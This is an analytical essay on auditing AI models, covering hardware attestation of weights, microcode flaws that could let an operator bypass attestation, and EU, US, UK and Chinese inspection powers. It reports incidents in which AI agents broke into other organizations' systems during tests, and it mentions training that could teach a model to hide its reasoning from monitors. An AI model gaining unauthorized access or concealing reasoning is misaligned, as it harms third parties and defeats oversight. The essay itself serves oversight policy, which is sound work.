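The developer may not know what happened either. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At their worst, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. During that time, Anthropic could have sincerely told an auditor that customers were getting the model it had tested.

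### Attestation and the microcode beneath it

Hardware attestation could replace the statistical guess with an exact match. For a model under audit, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The auditor examines the weights on the developer's premises and publishes their hash.
2. The developer loads the model into a trusted execution environment, where a small program that the auditor has also reviewed computes the hash of the weights.
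3. The processor signs a report that identifies the program and includes the hash, using a key that the processor's maker vouches for.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the auditor's before it sends a prompt.

The hash identifies the weights without revealing them, so the developer's usual reasons for secrecy don't apply to it. The developer could record the same hash at the end of the training logs, which would link those logs to the model that customers use. An auditor could also run tests inside the protected environment and get a signed record of which inputs went to which weights. If the developer later released the weights of a retired model, anyone could check them against the hash and repeat the tests.

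Frontier models do not yet come with identifiers of this kind. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protected system has to include them too. The signed report has to cover the model's instructions and settings as well as its weights. In three incidents in 2025, someone deployed altered hidden instructions to the version of Grok on the social network X, and a hash of the weights would not have changed in any of them.

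All of this depends on the processor, including microcode that neither the auditor nor the customer can read. After EntrySign, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* told customers they could confirm AMD's fix by looking for microcode version 219 or later in the attestation report. The update is encrypted, so customers have to trust AMD's account of what it does. On Intel's processors, attestation also depends on MCHECK, another hidden component. An AI auditor who relies on attestation is therefore trusting part of a processor that Google's own reviewers were not allowed to inspect.

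Between February and August 2026, Google Cloud published four bulletins about flaws in this protection, two for Intel and two for AMD. The August bulletin covered Intel firmware flaws that could let a machine's operator bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. One of the AMD flaws, announced in April, could have let the operator write into a customer's protected memory. On a machine running an AI model, someone might use a flaw like that to alter the weights after the processor had attested to them. Google had fixed its own servers in each case, and the bulletins do not report any use of these flaws against an AI model.

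These attacks require control of the machine, so they are a bigger worry in an AI audit than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud company usually has little reason to attack its own customers. An AI developer that runs its own servers is both the operator and the company under audit, so attestation has to resist attacks by the party that has the most access and may have the most to hide. If the developer rented machines from a cloud company instead, it would need that company's help to cheat.

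Even so, attestation is better evidence than the developer's word. Intel and AMD have no obvious reason to help an AI company deceive its auditors, and exploiting a processor flaw is a much more deliberate act than forgetting to mention a new model version. Statistical tests can provide a second check because they don't depend on the processor. The auditor's report should list the microcode version as a condition of the finding, which should lapse if the processor maker announces a flaw in that version.

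## What regulators can inspect in processors and in models

An outside auditor, even one working inside the company, sees only what the company agrees to show. A regulator may be able to demand more and fine a company that refuses. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models, including their weights. The main rules for processors contain no equally explicit provision for microcode.

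### What processor makers have to show

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. The maker writes a "security target", a document that defines the product and the threats it should resist, and an accredited laboratory checks the product against it. The standard has seven levels of assurance, and from the fourth level up, the laboratory examines how the maker implemented the security functions, which can mean reading source code or a chip's design files. A laboratory could read microcode if the maker included it in the security target's definition of the product and chose one of these higher levels.

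The manufacturer makes both choices, though. Makers of smart-card chips routinely choose high levels because banks and governments expect it. Buyers of PCs and servers are more likely to see a certificate for an operating system, and the laboratory that evaluates that system usually assumes the processor works correctly.

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian governments' standard for products that encrypt data. A laboratory reviews the product's source code and checks its output against known answers. If the product is a program, the certificate lists the processors on which the laboratory tested it. Many processors have special instructions for encryption. These checks would catch an instruction that was always wrong, but not microcode that gave wrong results for only a few values. Another company's program can pass without Intel or AMD supplying their microcode.

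AMC 20-152A, the EU aviation safety agency's guidance on electronic hardware in aircraft, including commercial chips, explicitly addresses microcode. If a chip's maker controls the microcode and has qualified it together with the chip, the company seeking approval for the aircraft equipment can treat the microcode as part of the chip. If the maker has not qualified the microcode, or the company has altered it, the company should propose another way to show that the microcode is acceptable. The company should also assess the maker's published list of known errors. A regulator can therefore approve the equipment without anyone outside the chip maker having read the microcode.

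The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to giving regulators a general power to demand information. It lists microprocessors with security-related functions among its "important" products. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to document how they design and develop these products and handle vulnerabilities, and national authorities will be able to demand the data and internal documents they need to check this. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The Act applies to a product's code in general, so it should cover microcode, but it does not explicitly give authorities the right to read a decrypted update, and it is unclear how much Intel or AMD would have to hand over.

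Two of the Act's requirements are relevant to the claim that an update fixes the named flaw and changes nothing else. Makers will have to deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. They will also have to publish a description of each vulnerability they fix, though they can delay publication for good reason. Intel's one-line description of its February 2026 microcode flaw might then be too vague to comply. But neither requirement gives customers a way to check that an update contains only the fix.

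### The EU's powers over AI models

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office. Developers have had obligations since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 101*, official Commission web pages that reproduce the Act as it stood in late July, set out its main powers. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could affect the EU as a whole.

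| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it can get | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Any time | What the developer volunteers | Regular since 2025 |
| Information request (Article 91) | To assess compliance | Documents and answers | First sent in August |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | If that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Access to the model | None |
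| Required measures (Article 93) | After a breach, or if there is a serious systemic risk | Fixes, limits on sale, or withdrawal of the model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

On its help site for the Act, the European Commission calls compliance dialogues, listed at the top of this table, its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

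The Commission can request the documentation that developers must keep, including the general description of training under Annex XI, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A developer is still responsible if its lawyers send an incomplete or misleading answer.

The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before evaluating a model. The Office can then request access through APIs (interfaces that let programs send requests to the model) or by other technical means, "including source code". Article 92 does not mention weights. The European Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since August 10.

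### Access to weights, without a log

Under Article 2 of that regulation, the Commission can request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to ...".

This access goes well beyond what outside auditors are publicly known to have received. For example, someone who can change a running model's internal state can do steering experiments. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the AI Office wanted to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, it could justify API access much more easily than access to the weights.

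A developer might comply in name only, for example by offering a connection too slow for evaluators to finish their tests. The Commission can therefore set minimum technical requirements, including for speed. The developer must also remove any constraint that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The most unusual provision lets the Commission require the developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. The Commission could therefore run private tests on the developer's machines, which METR's team at Anthropic can't safely do. It would still need a way to confirm that the logging was off, because the developer controls the machines and could keep a hidden record.

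Article 2 doesn't name training records. Source code could include the code that assembled each grader's input, and some employees can presumably read the training logs. The Commission could also ask for the records in an information request, but only if it needs them to assess compliance.

Suppose the AI Office wanted to check a developer's statement that nobody penalized a model's written reasoning in training. The developer could object that the records are irrelevant because the Act does not forbid such penalties. The Commission's best reply would be that the developer has to assess systemic risks properly. If that assessment relies on monitoring the model's reasoning, a penalty that taught the model to hide things would undermine it. This seems a good argument, but there is no public sign that the Commission has tried it. The Commission does say, however, that its panel of scientific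 advisers held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control of models, and that the topics included how well people can monitor them.

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A frontier model may be on sale for only a few months, so an investigation could easily continue after the model is withdrawn. Evaluators could then examine the model only if the developer had kept the weights and logs.

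### Who would do the inspecting

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can select them through an open call, hire them through ordinary procurement, or choose members of its Scientific Panel directly. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on June 1. The panel can also formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation.

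When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, the regulation requires it to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources. It must also consider any contract the expert has had with the developer, or with other developers, in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission would therefore have to weigh METR's arrangement with Anthropic before appointing METR to evaluate a Google model.

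The rule doesn't automatically exclude such experts, and there is a good reason for it, since a firm that depends on one developer's goodwill may be lenient with the whole industry. But developers have decided who can work on closed models, so the people with the most relevant experience tend to have contracts that raise doubts about their independence. The Commission may have to choose between a very independent evaluator with no experience inside a frontier developer and a less independent one who has that experience.

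The AI Office has few people of its own for this work. In June, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit assigned as many people to each developer as METR has at Anthropic, covering six developers would take its entire staff, leaving nobody to review responses to its information requests.

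In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) called the EU AI Office significantly under-resourced and noted that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. Christoph cited the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. At the current pace, developers will have released many more generations of models by then.

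### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests, each titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

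Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. It did not send these questions to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

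The question about outside evaluators could be useful, since developers seldom publish the terms of access. The answers haven't been made public. If they are complete, the AI Office now knows more than anyone else about what auditors can see across the industry.

If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring it. Christoph gave the maximum fine for refusing information or access as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets the same limit for these refusals as for other breaches, which is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculated that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

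In the first hard case, AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. If the formal answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have met the condition for an evaluation.

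By early December, no order for access to any model had become public. The Commission might have issued one confidentially, although its stated preference for dialogue makes that less likely. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did get access to Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic had offered it access to its Mythos model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA got access three months after Anthropic had released the model to selected partners.

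### Models that nobody has released

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened in those tests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese business site, explains why. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is a company that puts a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A developer could therefore argue that it has no duties for a model it has only tested internally.

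If that reading is right, the Commission can't inspect models while they are used only internally, when they pose some of the greatest risks, because developers use their strongest models internally before they sell them. But the Act already covers part of development, since developers have to notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, which can be long before release. Stan also reported that one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. It would be odd if the Act covered Sol when customers used it but not when OpenAI tested it, though a court might still read the definition that way.

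Members of the European Parliament have complained about how little the AI Office knew. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Benifei called on the office to use its powers more actively. The office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter more than its power to demand weights. It can't request records of an event it doesn't know about, and an employee may know of a training fault or an escaped agent that the company has left out of its documents.

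### The United States

US policy in 2026 has focused more on whether a model can be released than on what an inspector can see. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

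After June, a developer has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" request from a government that can take its product off the market. It is unclear whether officials can then inspect only a model's answers or much more. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

The Commission can act quickly too. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including stopping a developer from offering a model, before it opens formal proceedings. But it must base the order on the AI Act, whose rules on inspection and appeal are public.

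The voluntary White House Accord may soon produce more inspections than the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may be hired before they know exactly what to check. An auditor of internal controls might check whether a company has a procedure for reviewing its graders, but not read any grader's input. Nvidia also makes processors, but there is no indication that its auditor will examine chip firmware.

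Federal agencies can also use older laws. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A company can't simply decline a subpoena, so the US has a way to obtain internal records. But the agency has to connect its questions to unfair or deceptive practices. A false public statement about how a company trained its model might qualify.

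Some states have gone further on routine audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, disclose how much they used outside evaluators, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but it does not require an outside audit. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers the development of models as well as their release, according to Huxiu. Huxiu also lists annual third-party audits among the ways state legislation indirectly controls training. That requirement presumably comes from the Illinois act, since it isn't in California's. Most disclosure duties still begin when a developer deploys a model.

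An annual audit could suit a developer's procedures, which change slowly, but it is a poor way to check individual models, because a developer may release and retire a model between audits.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK government set up AISI without statutory powers, and the institute has tested models by agreement with their developers. Its access to Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards shows that such agreements can provide quite extensive access. AISI also has technical staff who can use that access, which probably does more to persuade developers than a legal threat would. If a developer stopped cooperating, though, AISI would have no legal power of its own to require access.

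China's rules on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, two years before the EU's obligations, let the authorities inspect services that companies offer to the public. A company under inspection must explain the source, size, type and labeling of its training data and how its algorithm works. It must also give inspectors the technical and data support they need. The rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't cover unreleased models either.

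### Processors and models compared

On paper, EU law now gives regulators deeper access to AI models than to processors. The AI Act's implementing rules name weights and employee-level access, while the Cyber Resilience Act refers more generally to the data needed to assess a product's design. If theft were the only concern, one would expect regulators to have less access to models, because stolen weights are worth far more than a stolen microcode update. The difference probably arose because lawmakers saw advanced AI models as a possible danger to the whole EU and processors as components of other products.

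In practice, inspectors have examined processors more than models. Common Criteria laboratories have examined smart-card chip designs for many years as a normal condition of sale. The Commission has had its power over models for only four months. It also began slowly under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year.

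The smart-card industry also has an established market of laboratories that know how to attack and examine its products, which AI lacks. The maker usually pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Under the AI Act, the Commission picks the experts, and a developer can only send it reasoned objections. That is better for independence, if the Commission can find enough experts. A regulator who wanted to read Intel's microcode would have even fewer to choose from, because hardly anyone outside the makers has practiced on a current design.

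The public may learn less from a regulator's inspection than from a private audit. Common Criteria schemes normally publish the security target and a certification report, so a buyer can see what the laboratory examined and what it left out. FIPS 140-3 certificates come with a public description of the product's security rules. The EU's regulation on model evaluations does not require findings to be published. It generally forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets from formal proceedings, although the Commission may disclose information if there is an overriding interest and it gives at least a week's notice.

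METR, by contrast, has published tables of what it could not discuss, as well as criticism of Anthropic's evidence. An EU evaluation could go deeper than METR's work, yet customers might learn only that the Commission had closed a case. The Commission should publish at least what access its experts had, which questions they tried to answer and whether they succeeded. A developer would struggle to show that any of this was a trade secret.

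### Developers' objections

Developers have good reason to worry about the security of their weights, and switching off logs removes one way to detect a break-in. The regulation partly addresses this risk by requiring the Commission to assess an expert's security before appointing them, and by allowing it to end the appointment if the expert no longer protects confidential information adequately. Article 2 does not require developers to hand over a copy of the weights, so the evaluation could take place on their premises.

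The answer on logging is weaker. An evaluator who tests a model without its safeguards and keeps no record could cause an accident that nobody can reconstruct. When AISI's test of Mythos 5 went wrong, Anthropic could examine what had happened because transcripts existed. The Commission could solve this by keeping its own log and showing it to the developer only if something goes wrong. The regulation allows this but does not require it.

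Trade secrets might also leak through the legal process. A company that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, and the Commission's file could contain a competitor's documents. Under the regulation, only a limited number of the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see unredacted documents. They may not pass on what they read, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it, they have to tell the Commission. These protections are fairly strong, but a technical expert who moves between companies remains a risk because they can't forget what they have read.

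Another objection is that the Commission would act as both investigator and judge. It chooses the experts, sets the terms of access, decides whether a developer has complied and imposes the fine. A developer can reply to preliminary findings, but only in 50 pages, plus annexes. The final rules allow at least 21 days for the reply. The draft would have allowed as little as 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. This protects developers against an unfair penalty, but a ruling years later would not undo the disclosure of something the Commission should never have seen.

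The US government opposes international AI regulation because it thinks regulation would hold back innovation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen has replied that good regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. Neither statement has much to do with inspection. An evaluation under Article 92 doesn't have to delay a release, since the Commission can examine a model that is already on sale. It would take up the developer's engineers' time, which would burden a small company more than Google or OpenAI.

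A unit of 36 people may not be ready to interpret a frontier model's weights, as developers could also argue, and reading internal activity has so far been an unreliable way to audit a model. The Commission therefore has reason to begin with records that its staff can understand, such as the exact inputs to a sample of graders.
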